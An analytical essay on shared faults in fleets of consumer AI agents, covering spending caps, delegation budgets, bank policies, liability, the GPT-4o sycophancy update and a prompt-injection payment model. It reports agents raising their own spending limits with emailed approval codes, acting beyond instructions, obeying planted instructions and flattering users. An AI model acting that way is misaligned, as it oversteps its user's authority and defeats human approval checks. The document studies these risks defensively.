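A sceptic can accept all the formulas above and reply that ρ is unknown for real consumer fleets. No figure appears to be public for Muse, Dots or Instinct. If ρ were one in a million, the standard deviation of the daily loss in the $50 example would be only about $5,000, which a large company would barely notice. The trading experiment can't provide this figure, because it measured how similarly models trade rather than how often users lose money together.

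This objection is fair against anyone who claims to know the size of the risk, but it is a weaker reason to treat users' faults as independent. In a fleet of 10 million, the shared part of the variance exceeds the independent part once ρ is above about one in 10 million. ρ also varies within a fleet, depending on the fault and the users involved. It could be close to 1 for a wrong default among people renewing car insurance, and close to 0 for accidental file deletions on isolated machines.

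A provider could begin to estimate ρ from its own records. In the example, the daily number of victims would have a standard deviation of about 32 if faults were independent. If the provider observed 320 instead, ρ would be about 0.00001, averaged over all causes. Nagaraj and Lee caution that a provider can't use such totals to distinguish a shared flaw from a fault that spreads between agents.

Ordinary records are also of little use for estimating the risk of rare disasters. A fleet with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a common fault each day, ten times the chance in the example, would still have a better than 90% chance of having none in its first three months. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend trying a range of assumed values instead of relying on a single estimate. Providers could narrow that range with experiments, for instance by showing the same misleading page to thousands of test accounts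 with different histories and counting how many fail together.

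## The view that agents should have little authority over money

Nobody knows how often a shared fault will affect a real fleet of agents, but banks, providers and users can decide in advance how much money one agent can lose. If an agent can reach only $500, its user can't lose more than $500 through it, whether the cause is a bad update, a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake. Such a limit reduces the harm to each user, but not the number of users affected.

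People who favour small limits assume that some faults will always get through. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026), an independent researcher, points out that an attacker can induce an agent to send out confidential documents only if the agent has a way to send them, such as an email tool. Muruaga therefore designed a system to limit the damage after an attacker has taken over some component.

Faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, cites a public record by the security firm Manifold that lists 59 incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. A limit already in place works even while nobody knows that anything is wrong.

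Some agents exceed their instructions even when nobody has attacked them. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, describes an investor who asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Another investor said Instinct had sent an email in her name without consulting her. A $500 cap would not have prevented either action. Even requiring the user to approve every payment might not have prevented the booking if the restaurant charged nothing until he cancelled.

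### Five limits compared

Suppose a user keeps $6,000 in a bank account, and a fault makes the agent waste $100 a day, which nobody notices until day 70. With no limit on the agent's spending, the account is empty after 60 days. The table shows how five limits would change the loss. Apart from the 70 days, all the numbers are invented.

| Limit | Loss by day 70 | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
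| None | $6,000 | |
| Read-only access | $0 | The user acts on the agent's bad advice |
| Spending cap of $50 a day | $3,500 | The agent or an attacker raises the cap |
| Separate account holding $500 | $500 | Automatic top-ups |
| Approval of each payment | $0 to $6,000 | The user approves without reading |
| Permission that expires after 30 days | $3,000 | The user renews it out of habit |

Read-only access gives the strongest protection because the agent can look at balances and past spending but can't move money. Google and Anthropic both offer read-only tools for personal finances, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The agent could still expose the private information it sees.

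A spending cap limits how fast money can leave, so the total loss still depends on how long the fault lasts. A cap on each purchase is even weaker, because the agent can make many small purchases. Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, advises giving the agent a separate account, Kiplinger reports. The loss then stops when the balance runs out, and a declined payment may alert the user to the fault. This works only if the agent can't also log in to the main account.

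Permissions that expire limit how long a fault can last. Chase customers who share account data with outside services can set the permission to last six months, a year or "always", according to Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes*. Even six months is more than twice the 70-day median in Manifold's record, so expiry would do little to stop a typical fault early. It is more useful for ending permissions that users have forgotten about.

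How well approving each payment works depends on the user's attention. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to set firm spending limits and to check the seller, item, quantity, total price and payment method before every order. Few people will do those checks for a weekly grocery order. Muruaga's system asks for approval only when an action scores above a threshold for irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity. One suggested target is that fewer than 15% of actions should need approval, while fewer than 1% wrongly go ahead without it. A user whose agent takes 40 actions a month would then see at most five requests and might read them properly. Muruaga hasn't tested this with real users.

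### A budget that agents pass down

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent. The agent renewing a user's car insurance might ask a second to collect quotes, and the second might ask a third to fill in a form. An attacker who takes over any of them gains that agent's authority. Muruaga's "blast-radius budget" is meant to stop authority from growing as tasks pass down this chain.

Software outside the model gives each resource r, such as a file or a way of sending email, a score between 0 and 1. With the default weights, the score is

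blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope measures how many people or systems a mistake would affect. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a calendar entry gets 0.14 and a shared team document gets 0.40. An external email gets 0.78, partly because nobody can take it back once it is sent.

Each agent has a ceiling, β_max, and a running count of the budget already used, β_consumed. It can use a resource only if its permissions cover that resource and

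blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed

The set of resources that pass both tests is the agent's maximal blast radius. When an agent (the parent) delegates to another (the child), the child's permissions can only stay the same or shrink, and its budget ceiling can't exceed the parent's. Whatever the parent has already used also counts against the child's budget. The child therefore has no more budget left than the parent, and any resource it can use must also pass the parent's two tests. The same holds at every further step, so no agent in the chain can reach more resources than the agent that delegated to it.

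Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1 and changes a calendar entry. It has 0.86 left, enough to send an external email. It then delegates to a second agent, and the paper's conservative default cuts the ceiling by 30% to 0.7. After subtracting the 0.14 used on the calendar change, the second agent has 0.56, enough to open the shared document but not to send the email. If it opens the document, the chain has used 0.54. A third agent's ceiling would be 0.49, less than the chain has already used, so it couldn't even change a calendar entry.

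The 30% cut is optional. The proof holds without it, but a child may then have as much authority as its parent. The scores also don't measure money. The full budget has six ceilings, including one on irreversible actions, so it can allow two transfers and refuse a third. But the system doesn't check whether the details of an individual action are sensible, and it would need a separate spending cap to distinguish a $40 transfer from a $4,000 one.

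The proof also doesn't cover the total harm across a fleet. It compares each agent with the one above it in a single chain, within one session. If 10 million users' agents each stay within a $200 limit, a common fault could still cost $2 billion. Instinct has a much smaller fleet, but its founder, Noah Shinn, says purchases through the service are approaching $1 billion a year, according to Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. That is about $2.7 million a day. If a bad update misdirected a tenth of one day's purchases, users would lose about $270,000 even if every agent stayed within its own cap. Limiting that loss would require a fleet-wide control, such as a pause when payments to one new recipient suddenly rise.

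### Agents that raise their own spending limits

A spending cap is only useful if the agent can't change it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, tested this on a real product, Circle's digital wallet for AI agents. Each wallet held 10 USDC (about $10 in digital currency), and the agent could spend one cent a day. Raising the cap required a one-time code that Circle emailed to the user. The code was supposed to show that a person had approved the change, but the agents had access to the user's email.

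The researchers asked agents running on ten models to pay three one-cent bills, which together exceeded a daily cap that the researchers never mentioned. Without any attack, nine of the ten models used an emailed code to raise their own cap in at least one of 20 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to raise its cap. It paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining bills to the user.

One run in 20 is a low threshold, and the rates varied widely between models, with no clear link to capability. But even a low rate matters to someone who uses an agent often. A model that raises its cap in 5% of such tasks has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tasks. The sums were tiny, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would treat a cap of $500 the same way. An agent might also reasonably infer that a user who wants three bills paid would want the cap raised, which is why the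 user should make the decision.

In a second test, an attacker's email urged the agents to raise the cap while they paid the bills. The email made no clear difference. Seven models raised the cap at least once, compared with nine without the email. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised it less often because they recognised the email as suspicious and deferred to the user.

The attack had more effect when the agents' only task was to summarise the inbox. Five of the ten models raised the cap and paid an attacker who impersonated the user by email. The Qwen and DeepSeek models did this often and Gemini 2.5 Flash once, while the newer Gemini model and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. An agent summarising email has no reason of its own to spend money, whereas an agent with bills to pay already has a reason to raise its cap, so the attack adds little.

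Circle has since warned users against giving an agent access to the inbox that receives the codes. Breckenridge and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which they call an inalienable human in the loop. They prove that approval can't be secure if the user and the service share no secret beforehand and every message between them passes through a device the agent controls. The agent can read whatever the user sees and send whatever the user could send, so the service can't tell the agent from the user. A separate device can solve this only if it can prove to the service that it holds the key used for approvals.

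Their prototype, Countersign, uses a phone as the separate device. An app shows the requested action, the user confirms with a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone signs the request with a key that neither the user nor the agent can copy. The service checks the signature, along with evidence from Apple or Google that the app is genuine. Codes sent by text or email fail the researchers' test. One gap in Countersign is that the service can't verify that nobody has tampered with an iPhone's operating system.

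The design ensures that a person approved the payment, but not that they read the request. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly leave rubber-stamping out of scope. Countersign would have stopped the agents in the experiment from raising their own caps, but a user who confirms every request by habit would still approve a bad payment.

### What US banks did in October and November 2026

JPMorgan Chase announced on 13 October that it would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* quotes its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, telling analysts, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them." Three days later Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm blocked 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money, according to the National Law Review (2026). Citi also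 confirmed that it doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions. All three firms allow, or are developing, some form of read-only access.

These banks had a practical reason to block agents instead of letting them spend small amounts. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's systems can't tell it apart from the customer. The agent has the same permissions as the customer, and the bank has no separate record of what it does. The bank therefore can't set a lower limit for the agent, such as $500.

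On 22 October Axios reported that banks had detected agents operating inside accounts. Some had contacted call centres or apparently acted independently of their users, and Vogel mentions one that made an unauthorised call to a bank to file a complaint. But Gulf News says a banking source told Reuters that such activity isn't necessarily unauthorised if the customer shared the login voluntarily. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish that there were widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though a source familiar with the bank said it had seen no rogue ones. The banks were responding to a risk, but the reports give little idea of how large it is.

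Other banks changed who bears the risk. Wells Fargo's customer notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The bank may also block some tools. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, customers are responsible even when an agent exceeds its instructions. They must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it if the bank asks.

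Chase's Digital Services Agreement forbids outside parties to log in with a customer's details. It also transfers risk to customers in a similar way, because a customer who lets an agent in anyway authorises everything the agent does. Realtid dates the change to 27 October, while the National Law Review gives the updated agreement's effective date as 1 January 2027. Under Citi's November terms, customers bear the loss even if a hacker takes over the AI tool or the tool leaks their login. PNC and Citizens issued similar terms or warnings in November.

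Besides security, banks have a financial interest in limiting what agents can do. Many current accounts pay about 0.1% interest, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%, and an agent could move idle money automatically. A customer with $6,000 would earn $6 a year at 0.1% and $240 at 4%. The National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan Chase is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money to earn more interest. Citi's new terms don't apply to its own AI tools.

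An agent with a customer's password is a security risk whatever the bank earns from deposits. If banks offered outside agents a secure connection, it would be easier to tell whether they were protecting customers or their own deposits. A bank concerned only with security should then let an agent that meets its standards move money to a competitor. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks argues that banks should support agents that act at a user's direction, though he calls read-only access a sensible interim step.

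US regulators may decide part of this dispute. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) would have required banks to share account data, free of charge, with services that customers authorise. A federal court blocked its enforcement, and in August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed revision for White House review. The revision may settle whether banks can charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative.

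### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

US law gives bank customers some protection that a contract can't remove. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days loses at most $50 to unauthorised transfers. Reporting later generally raises the limit to $500, and a customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after it appears on a statement can lose more.

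The law treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and it brings the customer no benefit. This generally excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card or login, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. A customer who gives an agent a password and gets the wrong insurance policy will therefore probably struggle to get the money back from the bank.

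It is less clear whether a transfer caused by prompt injection counts as unauthorised. The customer never gave the attacker a password, which favours the customer, but the agent that made the transfer had one. Under Wells Fargo's May 2025 terms, set before agents became popular, a transfer that a customer makes after being tricked isn't unauthorised, according to La Nación's *Wells Fargo hace un movimiento importante para enviar dinero desde EE.UU* (2025). A bank that treats the agent's acts as the customer's own could argue that the same rule applies when the agent is tricked.

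Banks' terms alone can't settle who is liable. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for unwanted transactions by people they had authorised, "unless prohibited by applicable law". EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* notes that contractual warnings don't automatically make customers liable for every loss involving an agent. Wells Fargo's demand for proof of revocation could also be challenged, because what matters under Regulation E is the customer's notice to the bank. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, adds in comments relayed by Realtid that an agent might continue after the customer has correctly told it to stop.

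Customers may not be able to recover the money from the agent's provider either. Instinct's terms make the assistant the user's legally binding agent and make the user fully responsible for its mistakes, according to Sada El-Balad's *مساعد الذكاء الاصطناعي Instinct يُثير مخاوف أمنية واسعة بشأن الخصوصية والبيانات* (2026). Vogel writes that California law no longer lets a company escape civil liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. A customer who sues still has to prove the rest of the case.

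American Express is the main exception. Kiplinger describes it as the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI, though the article doesn't give the conditions or maximum payout. For other cards, Kiplinger compares an agent to a person who borrows the card and buys the wrong thing, which the bank treats as an authorised purchase. ConsumerAffairs recommends keeping records of the agent's instructions, spending limits and approvals, since these could help in a dispute. Most customers should probably assume for now that they will pay for their agent's mistakes, which is a strong reason to keep its spending limits low.

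### What strict limits cost the user

An agent with read-only access can find a cheaper insurance policy but can't buy it. Tighter limits also make agents less useful in tests. Muruaga tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that include planted instructions. The agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals.

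The loss was larger in banking, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. The agent completed about 27% fewer banking tasks under the stricter setting, which had no approvals. However, the system blocked every planted money transfer in a separate test.

"Consumers approve goals, not every click," Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired, according to a Swedish-language report in Realtid. A spending cap that allows routine purchases would suit such users better than constant approval requests, but the right amount varies. A $200 cap would often hinder the Muse users who average more than that per purchase.

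A connection designed for agents could make limits more precise. Sacks cites American Express, whose connection to Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. Schwab is also developing controlled connections, although its agents still won't be able to move money. If a bank could recognise an agent, it could enforce a $500 cap itself and ask for approval on a separate device for anything above that.

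## Whether one bad update or policy harms every user

A $500 cap limits what one agent can lose, but the agent's provider can still give the same bad instruction to every agent it runs. In the best-documented case, which involved a chatbot, OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days later.

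OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither account estimates how many of the 500 million people received harmful answers.

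### Why testing didn't stop the update

OpenAI adjusts its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

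A small change in weighting can do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer scores higher. If user ratings make up 30% of the score, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training starts to favour flattery.

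OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the trial users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake. The trial couldn't have shown whether the model was too flattering, because people tend to like flattery.

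It is unclear how much personalisation contributed. OpenAI says that user memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Willison, who was already suspicious of ChatGPT's use of earlier conversations, takes this to mean that memory may have contributed but was not definitely the cause. OpenAI published no figures comparing people who used memory with people who didn't.

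Afterwards OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even when trial results looked good. It also added tests for flattery, promised to give more weight to expert testers and planned an optional early trial for interested users. Its first account proposed more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, because no single default can suit 500 million people. Such a choice would help people whose chosen personality resisted the fault. But if all the personalities run on one model, a mistake in its training could affect them all.

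### From bad advice to bad actions

ChatGPT's flattery mostly took the form of advice, which users could ignore. If someone angrily says they want to cancel the family holiday, a flattering chatbot might praise the decision, but an agent with the same fault might cancel the bookings before the user calms down. Asking for approval first would help little, because the user would still be angry and would probably agree.

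An agent's mistakes can also be harder to see than a chatbot's. Chatbot users read the answers, so many could notice the flattery within days. When an agent renews an insurance policy in the background, its user may see only the confirmation and have nothing to compare it with.

A closer comparison is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the amount of reasoning the agent did by default, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which lowered the quality of the agent's code, and it removed the instruction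 four days later.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like one vague decline. The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users could have avoided the first change by choosing a higher reasoning setting, and Anthropic made that setting more prominent, but most kept the default.

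An earlier fault in Anthropic's infrastructure shows that a shared fault can affect users unevenly. From 5 August 2025, the company sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. About 30% of people using Claude Code in this period had at least one request misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones sent there too.

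A shared mistake can therefore miss some users and harm others to different degrees. In those two incidents the differences came mainly from timing, settings and server routing. In a personalised agent, the user's history can also change what the same policy does.

### Harmless memories that weaken refusals

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary memories make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, gives models the same requests with and without memories of a user. The memories come from long dialogues with ten invented people about work, hobbies and daily routines, and contain no attack. The researchers combined five models with five memory systems, each retrieving three memories per request. An automatic judge counted the harmful answers.

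| Model | Harmful answers without memory | Harmful answers with memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% of its original value. Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation". For example, a memory about hiking can make a dangerous question about fire look like one about campfires. When the researchers added more conversations about one theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme.

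The effect also varied between users. In a harder test, the researchers phrased harmful requests as each invented user might put them. The rate rose most for Deborah, who had lost close relatives and friends and depended on the assistant emotionally. It rose only slightly for Evan, who mostly talked about daily routines. A provider that tested its safety rules only on users like Evan could miss a serious weakness affecting people like Deborah, even though both had the same model and rules.

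Much of the damage could be repaired centrally. The researchers added a step that looks for memories that might excuse a harmful request and tells the model not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of harmful answers fell from 28–30% to 19–24% in three memory systems, close to or below the rate without memory. One of the three got noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions from memory. The experiment tested only single chatbot answers, so it doesn't measure how often an agent with tools would carry out a harmful request.

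Personal information also seems to encourage the kind of fault that GPT-4o had. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, scored 13 models from 0 to 100 on how well they avoided flattering users. When the researchers added a user profile, 11 of the 13 lost more than half their score, and GPT-5.4 fell from 76.2 to 10.3. Part of the drop may be legitimate tailoring, because the judge measured how far an answer moved towards the user's preferences. The researchers retested five of the models, asking them to consider first whether the personal information was relevant. This raised all five scores, but none exceeded 56.

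In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, and 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. A provider that looks only at averages could miss this kind of fault. If half its users lean towards one insurer and half towards another, an agent that tells everyone they are right would recommend each insurer half the time overall.

### A small bias multiplied by a fleet

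Personalisation can also make an agent spend more of its user's money. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments on 13 models. They invented 32 users who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, and had agents recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes to them. The same 200 options in each category were available to every user at the same prices, so any difference between users' recommendations came from what the agent knew about each user.

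When users stated no preference about price, many models recommended more expensive options to wealthier people, which may be what those people want. This is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are for recommendations, since the agents didn't buy anything.

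A $20 bias is still worth finding. Suppose a fleet has 10 million users, half of them wealthy enough to trigger it, and each of those 5 million buys two flights a year. Together they overpay by $200 million a year, or $40 each. If the prices one person pays typically vary by $150 from flight to flight, that person would need records of about 225 flights, or more than a century of travel, to detect a $20 difference with reasonable confidence.

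The provider could find the bias in an afternoon if it knew what to compare. It could send 10,000 identical requests from test accounts whose history suggests a wealthy user and 10,000 from accounts whose history suggests a poorer one. The average fares would typically differ by about $2 by chance, so a $20 difference would stand out. Ordinary sales records wouldn't show whether the agent was biased, because wealthy people may prefer better flights, and the biased agent might even score higher in a satisfaction survey.

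Isolation does not help here, because the agent uses only its own user's information. In the main test without a stated price preference, hiding the user's finances from the agent reduced the capable models' flight gaps from between $92 and $198 to $17 or less. Hiding other details could make the gap worse. GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew by 40% when the researchers withheld employment information. The agent could also infer wealth from emails.

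A price limit in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This supports using numerical spending limits, because "under $150" leaves less to interpret than "cheapest". Buying models from several companies looks less promising, because GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely gave more expensive recommendations to the same users, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95.

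Priyanshu and colleagues used mock catalogues, single requests and invented users who were either clearly rich or clearly poor. Real users' histories are less clear-cut, so the gaps in a consumer fleet could be smaller, but months of accumulated memories could also make them larger.

### Settings that are safe until a user combines them

Users' choices can create faults that don't exist in the provider's default version. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) studied this in simulated agents modelled on OpenClaw, a personal agent that users customise through text files. These files describe the agent's personality, user, memories and scheduled tasks. Users can also install "skills", which tell the agent how to use services such as Slack or a calendar.

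The researchers had a model propose harmful actions for each of 473 popular skills, 1,590 in total. For each action, CONTRA starts with default settings and searches for harmless-looking changes that might lead the agent to perform it. It tries up to 125 versions and builds on those that come closest to producing the action. All the tools are simulated, and a separate model judges whether the agent performed the harmful action.

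CONTRA found versions that triggered 39.2% of the actions, including at least one action for 75.1% of the skills. Another judge rated 91.8% of the successful versions as harmless in themselves. In one case, a general principle about keeping things tidy, combined with a scheduled Slack clean-up, led the agent to delete messages in bulk.

Changing one file was enough for only 8.3% of the actions, and most successes required changes to two or three. About 69% of the successes involved the file for scheduled tasks, which the agent performs without a user present and often without asking for confirmation. Commerce was among the safer categories, which is mildly reassuring for shopping agents.

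These percentages don't measure how often real users run into trouble, because CONTRA deliberately searches for failures. Most of the tests used one model, Gemma4-31b, though four others failed at similar or higher rates on a smaller set. The search does show that dangerous combinations exist and that reading each file separately can miss them.

A provider can't test every combination of settings. Twenty on/off settings allow more than a million combinations, most of which would have no users in a trial of 100,000 people. But those settings form only 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a provider could test. These small groups would be a sensible place to start, since most of CONTRA's failures needed changes to no more than three files. Free-text settings are harder to test because users can write anything in them.

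### How large a trial has to be

If just one user in 100,000 has a dangerous combination, a fleet of 10 million contains about 100 such people. A staged release may not find them in time. Let p be the chance that the fault strikes any one user during the trial and n the number of users in it. The chance of seeing at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/100,000, this reaches 95% when n is about 300,000, so a trial covering 1% of users is large enough only if there are at least 30 million users. Muse had 10 million accounts in October, so a 1% trial would include 100,000 people and have a 63% chance of containing a case. In the other 37% of trials, no case would appear, and the full release would then harm about 100 people.

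One case may not be enough either. A single complaint could be a user's own mistake, and some people never complain.

| What the provider needs for a 95% chance of noticing | Users in the trial | Fleet size at which 1% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One case | 300,000 | 30 million |
| Three cases | 630,000 | 63 million |
| One complaint, if 1 in 10 victims complains | 3 million | 300 million |

Targeted testing can do better. Suppose the fault can affect only people with a particular pair of settings, who make up 1% of users, and harms 1 in 1,000 of them. That is still 1 user in 100,000 overall, but a trial of 3,000 people with those settings would have a 95% chance of finding it. The provider would have to suspect that pair beforehand, and a search like CONTRA's could help identify it. An optional trial like the one OpenAI planned would be a poor substitute if the volunteers used the product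 differently from everyone else.

The fault in GPT-4o was common enough to show up in a small trial, but OpenAI missed it because it was measuring whether people liked the answers. Anthropic also tried changes on small groups first in 2025 and missed its bugs, partly because its tests were too noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A larger trial of the same kind would have given either company more precise results, but it would still have measured the wrong thing.

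The length of the trial matters too. OpenAI completed its release in about a day and needed two more to recognise the fault. If OpenAI had kept the release to 1% of users until Sunday, about 5 million weekly users would have been exposed instead of 500 million, although fewer complaints might have delayed the discovery. Even a month-long trial could be too short to reveal a bad insurance default, which may stay hidden until an accident.

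Privacy protection can slow discovery further. Anthropic says its internal controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the 2025 bugs harder to reproduce. The provider of a fleet that keeps each history on a separate encrypted machine could have the same difficulty, and would need to rely more on test accounts and voluntary user reports.

### What a rollback leaves behind

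A rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one, and an off switch stops the agents. Both limit how long a fault lasts, but only after somebody has noticed it, and a rollback can be slow. Anthropic corrected its routing error on 4 September 2025, a month after it began, but did not finish deploying the fix until 18 September. OpenAI's two steps in April 2025 were a sensible compromise, because new instructions gave partial relief while engineers prepared the full rollback.

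An off switch acts faster but can also cause harm. If it stops an agent that has cancelled an old insurance policy and not yet bought the new one, the user has no cover. A safer version would block new tasks and payments while letting agents finish or reverse what they had started. The provider would have to decide in advance which half-finished tasks are dangerous to abandon. It would also need controls outside the faulty component, because an agent running under a bad policy may misjudge when it is safe to stop.

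Neither measure reverses what agents have already done. Restoring last week's model doesn't recall an email or return the money for a non-refundable flight. Users can still reverse some actions, for instance by cancelling an insurance policy before the deadline, but each case needs separate work, and the deadline may pass before anyone tells the user about the fault.

Even finding out what happened can take months. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI searched about 50 petabytes of data after its agents accidentally hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A provider with millions of personal agents could face a similar task, with users to notify instead of organisations, although OpenAI's agents weren't consumers' personal agents and its search covered much more than one faulty release.

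A false memory left by a bad update can outlast the repair, as can an entry altered by an attacker. Suppose the update makes agents rank insurance by price alone, and one agent buys its user the cheapest policy. It then records that the user prefers minimal cover. The provider reverses the update a week later, but the agent reads that record at the next renewal and buys minimal cover again. In its accounts of the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI doesn't mention correcting memories saved while the faulty version was running.

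Providers could prepare for this by labelling each memory with the version of the model and policy that produced it. After a fault, they could set aside the memories the bad version wrote and have a corrected version rebuild them from the user's original messages. Deleting them would be simpler but would also remove true ones, such as a new allergy the user mentioned that week. If only the user holds the encryption key, the repair has to run on the user's machine. The labels would help less against memories planted by an attacker, since those can enter while the correct version is running.

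## Whether one planted instruction can take money from many users

An instruction planted on a web page can take money only from users whose agents read the page, obey the instruction and pay, whereas a bad update reaches every agent because the provider delivers it. Some people expect large thefts because the agents in a fleet run on the same model, so a text that fools one may fool thousands. Others think such thefts will stay rare because providers check payments before they go through and train models to ignore planted instructions.

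### Four steps from text to payment

For the theft to work, the agent has to meet the planted text, obey it and have the authority to pay, and every check has to let the payment through. In a fleet of N agents, the expected number of payments is

N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p is the share of agents that pass one step, out of those that passed all the earlier steps. The table uses illustrative numbers to trace a planted request for $3 through a fleet of 10 million agents.

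| Step | Share that pass | Agents left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the planted text | 1% | 100,000 |
| It obeys | 5% | 5,000 |
| It can pay without careful approval from its user | 20% | 1,000 |
| No check stops the payment | 50% | 500 |

The attacker collects $3 from each of 500 people, or $1,500 in total. A $50 spending cap wouldn't have prevented any of these payments, and many users would overlook a $3 charge. But at this rate of about one payment per 200 agents reached, the planted instruction would have to reach about 67 million agents to bring in $1 million.

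The example treats the four shares as fixed, but in practice the second and fourth could vary widely. Which pages an agent reads and whether it is allowed to pay depend mostly on its user. Whether it follows the planted instruction and whether a check catches the payment depend mostly on the model and software that the whole fleet shares. The 5% could mean that any planted text works on 1 agent in 20, or that 1 text in 20 works on every agent that reads it and the other 19 work on none. The average is 500 payments either way, but in the second case a text that works produces 10,000. If it also gets past the payment check every time, 20,000 people lose a total of $60,000.

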